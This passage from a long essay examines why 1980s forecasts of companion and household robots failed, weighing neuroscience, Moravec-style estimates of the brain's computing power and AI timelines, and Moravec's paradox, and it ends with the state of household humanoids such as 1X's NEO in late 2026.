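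Nobody specifies what a network's hidden units, those in the layers between input and output, should stand for. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about 24 people in two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The facts included who Colin's aunts were. After 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, the network also gave correct answers for the four it had not seen. Some hidden units had come to represent information that was not stated in the input. One distinguished English people from Italians, another tracked which generation a person belonged to, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

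This worked around Shannon's condition without refuting it. A computer still needs an exact description of what to do, but the programmer could now describe how to learn from examples instead of describing the brain or the finished skill. The trained network also had some of the quality Shannon imagined in 1961, because it represented each person as a pattern spread over several units.

Rumelhart and colleagues derived their learning procedure with calculus, not from a discovery about the brain, and noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found versions of it. They wrote that it was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", although they hoped it would encourage people to look for a more realistic one. In the same issue of *Nature*, Kathryn Murphy and Donald Mitchell explained that if a kitten can't see properly through one eye early in life, most cells in its visual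 cortex will respond only to the other. Experience clearly changed connections in a real brain too, but nobody knew the rule governing those changes. Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, still wrote that much was unknown about how the brain trains itself.

Crick, who had by then studied the brain for more than a decade, judged in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". One of his objections was that back-propagation needs error signals to travel backwards through the network, while a nerve fibre carries impulses in one direction. At the symposium around 1990, the neuroscientist Christof Koch was friendlier to the models but cautioned that they resembled the brain only in the broadest sense.

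Neuroscience had a more specific influence on networks that process images. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima designed one with alternating layers based on Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. Le Cun later trained a network with a related structure to read handwritten digits, and networks developed from it dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Neuroscience had much less influence on the transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Its main innovation, a way to process each word using the other words most relevant to it, did not come from brain anatomy.

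Biology seems to have mattered mainly because it led some researchers to try large numbers of simple, adjustable units when most of the field was writing rules. That is the best argument for the view that builders needed principles from the brain. Expert systems, which owed nothing to neurons, never became able to hold a conversation. But the ideas that neural networks borrowed date from between 1943 and the early 1960s. They were available in libraries by 1983, but most of the field had put them aside, so a shortage of neuroscience in the 1980s cannot explain why robot builders lacked them.

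There may be other principles, still undiscovered, that would have produced a good household robot by 1990. Nobody can rule this out, but to support it, someone would have to name such a principle and show that it helps.

### Brain maps and simulations since then

Neuroscientists have now mapped far more than they could in the 1980s. In the 1960s, the biologist Sydney Brenner decided against studying the fruit fly because its roughly 100,000 neurons seemed too many. Emmons writes that faster computers made similar studies practical only 26 years after the worm diagram. In October 2024, an international group published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

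A wiring map of a piece of mouse brain followed in 2025. Crick had written in his 1979 essay that "It is no use asking for the impossible", and his example was the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *Learning the language of the brain*, Clay Reid read the essay as a student in the early 1980s and later helped lead the MICrONS project, which set out to do roughly what Crick had called impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the main results in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

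More than 150 people worked on the project. They showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of neurons in a piece of its cortex, then sliced up that piece and took about 95 million electron-microscope images of it. The Allen Institute's *Revealing the largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) reports half a billion synapses, more than 200,000 cells and four kilometres of nerve fibre. Tracing that many synapses at the speed of the worm project would have taken about 1.5 million years.

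Zimmer (2025) wrote in The New York Times that the team had "achieved that impossible", though the piece was less than one percent of the mouse's brain. This is slightly generous, because Crick had asked how all the neurons were firing, and the team never recorded the whole piece at once. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a related study from the same month, reports that the team measured more than 70,000 excitatory neurons, the kind that stimulate other cells, in 14 separate sessions. It is still an extraordinary achievement, and Crick, who knew the field as well as anyone, had not expected it.

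The same study trained an artificial neural network to predict how the mouse's neurons respond to videos, and the network could also predict their responses to kinds of images it had not trained on. Researchers call such a model a digital twin. In 2026, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used a digital twin to find different images that excite the same neuron, and compared the results with how that neuron is connected to others. So neural networks now help scientists understand the brain, the reverse of what the explanation suggests.

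A digital twin predicts responses in part of the visual system but is not a working model of a whole mouse. Simulations built up from nerve cells have had mixed results. A 2024 model of the fly's brain, which used the wiring map and very simple neurons, correctly predicted many of the cells involved in tasting sugar and feeding. In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used a supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, but they had to estimate most of the connections because nobody has mapped them all.

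In 2023 a group at Princeton University activated the worm's neurons one at a time and tracked how the signals spread. The results often differed from what the wiring alone predicted, partly because of the long-distance chemical signals that White and colleagues had warned about. Simulated worms can crawl and move towards food, but by 2025, almost forty years after the diagram appeared, none reproduced the animal's full range of behaviour.

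### Whether better neuroscience would have given better dates

The remaining argument is that even if builders did not need to understand the brain, forecasters did, because otherwise they couldn't tell how far away the goal was.

Some people who thought hard about the differences between brains and computers avoided the worst mistakes. Shannon gave no date. Gordon Pask, a British researcher on learning machines, and Susan Curran believed that machines might one day surpass the human brain in more and more fields, but in their popular book *Micro Man* (1982) they wrote that computers able to think, converse and act like people were "still a long way off". That forecast has held up much better than Toren's prediction of a companion robot in the 1990s. Like Shannon, they thought part of the difficulty was that computers did one thing at a time. However, McCarthy reached a similar conclusion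 by thinking about logic and common sense, so caution did not require knowledge of neurons.

If Toren had had the mouse map in 1983, he would have seen half a billion synapses in a speck of tissue and might well have predicted a later date for his robots. But he could not have learned from it which of those connections a machine needed, or how long engineers would take to find a substitute. He would have been misled even more if he had assumed that machines could not converse until someone had completely simulated a 302-neuron worm. That simulation was still unfinished in 2025, by which time millions of people were talking to chatbots.

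Neuroscientists have also made poor forecasts about their own field, in both directions. Crick was too pessimistic about mapping a cubic millimetre. In 2009 Henry Markram, who was simulating a small piece of rat cortex in Switzerland, said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He had far more data than anyone in the 1980s, and the European Union later funded the Human Brain Project, which he initially led. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Crick was more careful in *Understanding the brain*, an interview recorded late in his life. He said scientists had only provisional guesses about what the brain's subdivisions do, and that the answers would take much longer than they had for the body's other organs.

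Better neuroscience would probably have improved the forecasts of the 1980s by making them less confident. It would have given people a reason to doubt Kato's mental ages and the robot makers' claim that they only had to integrate existing parts. But it would not have helped anyone predict that talking companions would arrive in the 2020s, because the method that produced them doesn't depend on knowing how the brain works. Moravec and Waltz did use brain research to calculate dates, but they took from it only an estimate of the brain's computing power.

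## The view that computers were too weak

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, trying to make a computer judge distances from a pair of camera images. The laboratory's mainframe was too slow at this to guide a moving robot, so he concluded that the work of a whole nervous system was much further out of reach. His adviser, McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that only ideas were missing. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) calls McCarthy's opinion the orthodoxy of the time. Muehlhauser quotes Minsky as saying in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory might possibly be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas", although Minsky doubted it. The 704 carried out fewer than a million instructions per second.

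If Moravec was right, no program could have turned a 1980s computer into a good companion or servant. He also gave numbers, so his explanation is easier to check than the one about the brain.

### From the retina to a date

Moravec made his argument in the book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998). He wanted a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already programmed, and he chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. Its 100 million or so neurons turn an image into signals about edges and movement, and a million nerve fibres carry these signals to the brain. Moravec counted this as a million detections per image, at about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's job would have to carry out

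1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Engineers call a million instructions per second 1 MIPS, so the retina is worth 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. In 1988 he did this by number of neurons and got 10 trillion instructions per second. In 1998 he used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. By the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given 1 trillion instructions per second, a hundredth as many.

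Moravec then asked when that much computing would cost about $1,000. Supercomputers would get there first, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, his summary of a later book, puts the speed of a 1997 personal computer at a little over 100 MIPS. Personal computers had to become a million times faster, or double in speed 20 times. That would take until 2017 at one doubling a year, or until 2027 at one every 18 months. Moravec wrote that home computers would match the brain "before 2030". In 1988 he had predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach his lower target by about 2020 or 2030.

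The same numbers show how weak the computers of the 1980s were. Apple's first Macintosh, from 1984, ran at half a MIPS, one 200-millionth of Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain. It would have needed 33 minutes to do what the retina does in one second, and more than six years to do what the whole brain does in one second. Its memory, an eighth of a megabyte, was 800 million times too small. Research machines were hardly better. A Sun-3 workstation, which cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s, ran at about 1 MIPS.

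Moravec had predicted earlier dates when he was younger. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million single-chip computers and match the brain in about ten years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he wrote in 1978, suggests that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade". Nobody funded a project on the Apollo scale, and he moved his dates back. His method depended on predicting what people would spend as well as what chips could do.

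### Thirty years at one MIPS

Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, so a shortage of computing power does not obviously explain why AI advanced so slowly. Moravec argued that AI researchers did not benefit from this growth. In the 1960s they used machines costing millions of dollars. As their funding shrank and their numbers grew, they moved to $1 million machines, then $100,000 minicomputers, then $10,000 workstations. Each offered much more computing power per dollar than the last, but all ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec considered barely enough for an insect.

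He thought progress since 1990 supported his view. Once cheap computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, and at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. A computer with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted Moravec's argument in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they could see that these fields needed faster machines. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, so evidence from the first group of problems might not apply to the second. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest.

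Moravec imagined a field with 1,000 researchers in which computing costs halved every year, and calculated that it would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If the field kept only ten researchers and gave them all the money, they would have enough in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error. This is a large concession, because it means that computing power sets the pace only if enough people are trying out ideas.

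Hanson's objection about knowledge was a good one in 1998, but language models have since weakened it. Conversation looked like the clearest case of a problem limited by knowledge, because a program needed countless facts that somebody would have to type in. Large neural networks now learn much of that knowledge automatically from text, though training them takes an enormous amount of computing.

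### Waltz's forecast

Waltz (1988), in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, made a similar forecast for a much more expensive computer. He worked for the maker of the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 processors and was probably the fastest computer in the world. It cost about $4 million, so he imagined joining five for $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day. By a colleague's estimate of the brain's computing power, the combined machine would still be 4 million times too slow to match it. If computers became 1,000 times faster every ten years, as an American military research programme intended, they would close that gap in about 22 years, and Waltz gave the date as 2012.

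Memory would take longer. Enough memory to match the brain would have cost $20 trillion, about ten times the US national debt at the time. The price had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate would reach $20 million around 2017. Waltz assumed a storage capacity for the brain 400 times the one Moravec assumed in 1998, but on this trend the difference moves the date by only 13 years.

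Waltz's date of 2017 was for the hardware only, so it is a poor example of a failed AI forecast. He wrote that hardware "may be the easiest part", and that understanding the mind and building the software would probably take well beyond that year. He thought programmers could never write such a system by hand, so it would have to learn much of its structure from experience. Even a machine with the right design might need the twenty years that a person takes to grow up.

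### How much computing a brain does

In a comment on Moravec's 1998 paper, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He instead counted signals between groups of cells, assuming 100 trillion links, each carrying about 100 signals per second, and one instruction per signal. That comes to 10¹⁶ instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that what matters is the result of a computation, "not the fuss in doing it".

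Moravec's own cross-check of his estimate for the brain was weak. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when choosing moves, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

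*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives its estimates in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer does per second on numbers with a decimal point. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed at under 10 percent. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina.

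| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Compared with a 1 MIPS workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | 1 million times faster |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 10 million times faster |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 100 million times faster |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion times faster |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 10 million to 100 billion times faster |

The comparison is rough because an instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but on any of these estimates the brain was at least a million times more powerful than a 1980s computer. The spread between the estimates matters much more for predicting when computers would match the brain. Carlsmith's plausible range covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, which take 13 years at Moravec's fastest rate and 27 years at his slowest.

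### Whether the brain's power can give a date

Even if we knew exactly how much computing the brain does, we would still not know how to write a program that does the same things. By the early 2000s several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. Yet in 2010, in Discover's *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was still hoping for a machine that could recognise objects as well as a two-year-old and use language as well as a four-year-old.

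Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole method is wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with an imaginary Moravec. He says the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing makes a neat graph. The amount needed falls as people learn more, and nobody knows how fast. Yudkowsky points out that the human brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks brains and AI systems use computation as differently as they use energy, so matching the brain's computation is no better a way to predict when AI will arrive.

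Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that evolution produced intelligence with this much computing power and no foresight, so engineers with the same amount should manage it fairly soon. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching spiders' vision and agility.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defends a version of the imaginary Moravec's reply. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who says that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took a very long time to produce them. All of this was true, but aeroplanes arrived soon anyway. Kokotajlo had guessed that the important factor was the ratio of an engine's power to its weight. He then had an assistant collect figures for old engines, and found that powered flight began at about the time engines matched bird muscle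 on this measure. He thinks engine progress determined the decade in which powered flight began, although the Wright brothers' experiments determined who flew first.

Kokotajlo argues that a stronger engine increases the number of flying machine designs that work, so inventors need less insight to find one. He expects the same of larger neural networks. A bad design can still fail with more power, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with an engine 100 times stronger. Kokotajlo calls the parallel between flight and AI weak evidence, and it is a single case, chosen by someone who already suspected the answer. But it does show that the brain's complexity is a poor reason to think that AI must be far away.

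In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a similar but more elaborate forecast. She used several biological quantities, or "anchors", to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) writes that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she expected better algorithms to make computing about 30 percent more effective each year, and by later measurements they tripled its effectiveness annually.

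Alexander compares the implied and measured yearly growth in "effective compute", which combines extra hardware with better algorithms. Cotra's model implied that it would grow about 3.6 times a year, but the measured rate was 10.7 times. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the first rate and about 140,000-fold at the second. With the newer figures, a later version of the model moves the forecast for human-level AI to about 2030.

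The evidence so far partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky had warned that nobody could graph progress in knowledge, and that was where Cotra made her largest error. He had also expected AI sooner than her model predicted. But Alexander finds no sign so far of the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought might make such calculations irrelevant, and most of the improvement since 2020 has come from more computing and better use of it. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether the brain was a sound anchor for the forecast or just a lucky choice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts trends in computing among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, and reports that forecasts from models built on them now centre on the 2030s.

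### What large neural networks needed

The strongest evidence that the computers of the 1980s were too weak is the amount of computation needed to train a language model. Rumelhart and his colleagues published their training method in 1986, so researchers had the basic procedure. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, by Alexander's figure. A 1 MIPS workstation doing one operation per instruction would have needed about 3 billion years. Even if modern algorithms had cut the work a thousandfold, it would have needed about 3 million years.

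This also helps explain why nobody had a talking companion in the early 2000s, when supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 estimate for the brain. That estimate was for running a mind, and training one takes far more computing. One image-recognition network Carlsmith cites took about a billion times as much computing to train as it uses to classify one picture. A machine that matched Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain would have needed about 32 years to train GPT-3, which is not much longer than the childhood Waltz had in mind.

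Moravec predicted part of this. In 1998 he expected that factories would train robot minds on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copy the results into every machine. At full speed, a supercomputer that powerful could have trained GPT-3 in 12 days. AI companies now do much the same, but they mostly run the trained models in data centres rather than in robots.

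Computing power alone would not have been enough. A researcher given a modern data centre in 1985 would still have lacked the transformer and the text to train it on, but could have tried thousands of ideas that were impractical on a workstation. Knowing about transformers would have been of little use in 1985 without the data centre.

### Moravec's dates in December 2026

The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec said it would. *Mind Children* projected a supercomputer capable of 10 trillion operations per second by about 2010, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million. The cheaper machine he predicted also arrived on schedule. According to Carlsmith, in 2020 a V100, a chip used for AI, cost around $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the speed Moravec had forecast in 1988 for that price. Memory has lagged. Moravec's 1998 paper also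 called for 100 million megabytes, and no home computer has close to that much working memory.

His forecasts for conversation and reasoning have held up better than almost anything else written about AI in the 1980s. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the peaks would be submerged within another half century. As of December 2026, machines can discuss almost any subject, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and finish programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. He deserves credit for saying in 1988 that this would have to wait until the 2020s or so, but he was partly lucky, because he expected the mind to run on a cheap computer and left out most of the cost of training.

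The forecasts for robot bodies were much less accurate. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, first published in 1999, Moravec predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. A year later, in *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, he postponed most of this, predicting a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the home by 2010 and robots for most simple chores from about 2020. The Roomba began to keep maps in 2015, and general household robots are only now going on sale. He gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with a human intellect, so that forecast is still open.

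A shortage of computing power cannot explain the delay. Moravec thought a chore robot needed tens of billions of calculations per second, and Nvidia's V100 chip could do thousands of times as many in 2020. He also believed that adequate arms existed and that only the artificial brain was missing. By his figures, enough computing power for a robot that dusts and takes out the rubbish was on sale years before anyone could build one that did the job reliably.

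## The view that everyday skills were the hard part

By Moravec's figures, computers were fast enough for simple housework years before any robot could do it reliably, so something besides computing power must have been missing. A common explanation is that forecasters misjudged which abilities are difficult because they ranked tasks by how much effort they take a person. Diagnosing a disease takes years of training, while a toddler can pick up a cup without being taught, so once a program could diagnose diseases, the hardest part seemed to be done.

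### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to match an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Others later called this Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also quotes Minsky's shorter version, "easy things are hard", in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

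Moravec explained the difficulty by evolution. Animals have been sensing their surroundings and moving through them for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. Large parts of the human brain evolved this way to handle sight and movement. Deliberate reasoning is a recent addition, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and it works only because the older parts support it. People notice skill at chess because most people play badly, but they overlook the older abilities used in tasks like buttering toast because these are unconscious and nearly everyone has them.

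The paradox is less of a law than it sounds, because people remember the surprising cases, where a task is easy for a child and hard for a machine, or the reverse. They rarely write about tasks that are easy for both, such as telling red from green, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Without a fair sample of tasks, we can't tell how well a task's ease for humans predicts its difficulty for machines.

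### Skills that nobody can write down

Dreyfus had made a related argument much earlier, in his 1965 report for RAND and his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He disagreed with most AI researchers of the time, who assumed that people behave intelligently by following rules, even if they don't know the rules. A physicist can write a formula for how sharply a cyclist must turn to stay upright at a given speed, but cyclists don't use it.

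He also pointed out that applying a rule takes judgment. For example, a rule might say to clear away the plates of people who have finished. A guest who has put down her fork may have finished, or she may be telling a story. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but applying the new rule requires the same kind of judgment, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have a feel for the situation, which comes from having a body and growing up among other people.

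The failures of expert systems supported Dreyfus's argument about rules. Mitchell calls these systems brittle because they often failed in situations their rules didn't cover. The specialists who supplied the rules had relied on common sense without noticing, so they left it out. Dreyfus was less reliable about what calculation could achieve. He was scornful of chess programs in 1965, and a chess program beat him two years later.

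Rodney Brooks based a way of building robots on a similar criticism. Shakey and its successors made a detailed internal description of a room and planned a route through it before they moved. In the late 1980s at MIT, Brooks built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors with very little in between. The bottom layer stopped the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards places worth exploring. If a higher layer failed, the robot could still avoid obstacles. One of the laboratory's robots, Herbert, roamed the offices looking for empty drink cans to take away.

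Like Moravec, Brooks pointed out that perception and movement took most of evolutionary history to develop, and that language and reasoning came only at the end. He thought engineers should work in the same order. The approach was good enough for the Roomba, which came from a company he co-founded, but it did not lead to human abilities. His group began building a humanoid robot called Cog in 1992, but nobody has yet got from insect-like behaviours to conversation by adding layers.

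### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell blamed four mistakes for AI's repeated swings between confidence and disappointment, and the robot forecasts contain examples of all four.

Researchers often treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. Shannon may have made this mistake. Brooks (2025) recalls in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that by 1961 Shannon's student Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm at MIT picking up and stacking blocks. That same year, according to Mitchell, Shannon said he confidently expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. His forecast for robots was far too early, though he gave no date for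 a thinking machine.

People also confuse what is easy for them with what is easy for a machine, as Moravec had said. Mitchell quotes Simon's view that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother. Anyone who believes that will leave out most of vision when estimating how long AI will take.

She next criticizes the habit of naming programs after the abilities their programmers hope they have. Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. He advised anyone who had called a piece of code UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and then try to convince people that it understood something. Robot makers had the same habit. RB Robot's president said the RB5X learned from experience, and Kato gave his machines mental ages.

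Finally, Mitchell criticises the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought draws on the systems we use for sensing and moving, and doubts anyone can separate human intelligence from bodies and emotions. Forecasters who compared a computer's speed with the brain's had assumed that this separation was possible.

The list is more useful for explaining old errors than for spotting new ones. Mitchell's examples of the first-step fallacy included claims that the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3 were steps towards general intelligence, and in 2021 the two claims sounded alike. Deep Blue led to very little outside chess, but GPT-3's successors hold conversations, write software and do mathematics, so the claim about GPT-3 now looks fairly sensible.

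### What it takes to clear a table

A person asked how to clear a table would probably say "take the dishes to the kitchen and wipe the table down", but a robot has to do considerably more than those instructions describe.

| Step | What it must sense | What it must infer | What it must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to take | Plates, shiny cutlery, transparent glasses | Who has finished eating, and that a phone or a child's drawing is not rubbish | Where its cameras point |
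| Reach the table | Chairs, people, pets, its own balance | Where somebody is about to step | Legs or wheels, with the arms held in |
| Pick up a glass | Its position, then pressure and slipping at the fingers | How full, heavy, fragile and greasy it is | Grip force and wrist angle |
| Carry it | Tilt and shifting weight | Which route is clear | Balance, while keeping the glass upright |
| Load the dishwasher | Gaps in the rack, contact with other dishes | Which way round each item goes, and what will melt | Position to within about a centimetre |
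| Wipe the table | Dirt, and how hard the cloth is pressing | Whether a mark is a stain or part of the wood | Steady downward force while moving sideways |

An adult barely notices most of these steps, and picking up the glass is harder than it looks. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of it, each with force N. Friction lets each finger hold up at most μN, where μ is a number that is lower for slippery surfaces. To lift a glass of weight W, the robot therefore needs

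2μN ≥ W.

A half-kilogram glass of water weighs about 5 newtons. If the coefficient of friction between finger and glass is 0.5, two fingers holding the glass must each press with at least 5 newtons. If the glass is greasy and the coefficient is only 0.2, each finger must press with at least 12.5 newtons. A camera can't measure the coefficient, and a robot that always squeezes hard enough for a greasy glass may break a thin one.

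People use touch to keep hold of objects. Brooks describes nerve endings in the fingers that pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before it falls. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Most robot hands are still grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have made many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and durable enough for industrial work.

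Choosing what to take is a different problem. It requires the common sense that Dreyfus wrote about, so even a robot with perfect hands would have failed at it in 1983. Today a robot could probably use a language model that interprets pictures to work out that it should leave the drawing alone.

### The order in which abilities arrived

In 2021 Mitchell named three technologies that had turned out much harder than people expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. The companion chatbot service Character.AI opened the following year. By October 2026 the self-driving taxi company Waymo had 4,000 vehicles, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news. Of the three, only the housekeeping robot has yet to arrive in a form that works by itself.

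Robots are the best evidence for the view that everyday skills were the hard part. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but almost thirty years later no company sells a robot that can reliably clear a table and set it for dinner.

Conversation fits the paradox much less well. For decades it looked like a perfect example, because writers such as Frude and Tebbutt thought chat was simple, yet nobody could program it. But the paradox also implies an order in which machines should acquire skills. Mitchell put "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines, along with walking down a crowded pavement, and put complex mathematical problems among the easier ones. That ranking fits one specialised program, which in 1996 proved a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for about sixty years. But language models reversed the order. They could chat fluently several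 years before they could prove theorems of that kind, and long before any robot could wash the dishes.

This is a problem for Minsky's version, in which whatever people do without effort is hard for machines. Moravec's evolutionary explanation fits better. Conversation is effortless, but language evolved far more recently than sight or balance, so by his reasoning it should have been one of the easier human abilities to copy. Moravec didn't draw that conclusion himself, and in his 1998 picture of the rising flood he put social interaction on the peaks with hand-eye coordination, among the last abilities machines would reach.

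Language models also did not need a body. Dreyfus and Mitchell both connected common sense with having one. Brooks admits that almost everyone in the field had expected language to need grounding in experience of the world, and that the success of programs trained only on text astonished him. A defender of the older view could be right that language models borrow their common sense from the people with bodies who wrote the text, and that they don't really understand what they say. But neither point helps explain why the forecasts failed, because a companion machine had to keep somebody company, and people have found that these programs do.

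The supply of examples explains the order in which machines acquired skills better than either effort or age does. People had already written billions of pages and put enormous numbers of photographs online, and programs learned language and image recognition from them. Programs had no similar supply of examples for washing dishes, because people had no reason to record what their fingers felt while doing it.

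Driving partly supports this. It depends on perception and quick movement, so by Moravec's argument it should have been very hard to automate, and it did take longer than car companies promised. But a driver uses only a few controls, which engineers can connect directly to a computer. Driving also mainly requires avoiding contact with objects, whereas housework consists almost entirely of handling them.

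Misjudging difficulty also can't fully explain the 1980s forecasts, because some people in the robotics industry judged it well. Engelberger compared a robot's work to assembling something with a mitten and chopsticks, and he still promised a household servant for 1991.

### Household humanoids at the end of 2026

Several companies now take orders for the kind of robot people expected in the 1980s. The best known is NEO, which 1X announced in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *NEO Home Robot*). NEO weighs 66 pounds and has a soft body with limbs moved by tendon-like cables. Its built-in language model lets it talk to its owner and remember earlier conversations. 1X promised that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights. The owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through a chore it doesn't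 know.

The expert does this by teleoperation, controlling the robot from a distance. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO, it put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the fridge. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in a Russian technology magazine, points out that an operator in a virtual-reality headset did all of it. In another test, by the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, the robot failed to pick something up off the floor and kept losing its balance. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, has said openly that operators would do much of the work at first, and that the first buyers must let employees see into their homes because the company needs the data to improve the product.

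1X planned to deliver its household robot NEO to customers in 2026, and the year is almost over. The first robots off the production line went to 1X's own laboratory and to internal home testing, according to an announcement that ohsem.me reposted. In May 2026, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the factory was in full production and that private customers would get their robots by the end of the year. At the end of August, Journal du Net's *Robots domestiques* (2026) still said deliveries would start at the end of the year. As of early December, nobody seems to have reported a NEO arriving at a paying customer's home.

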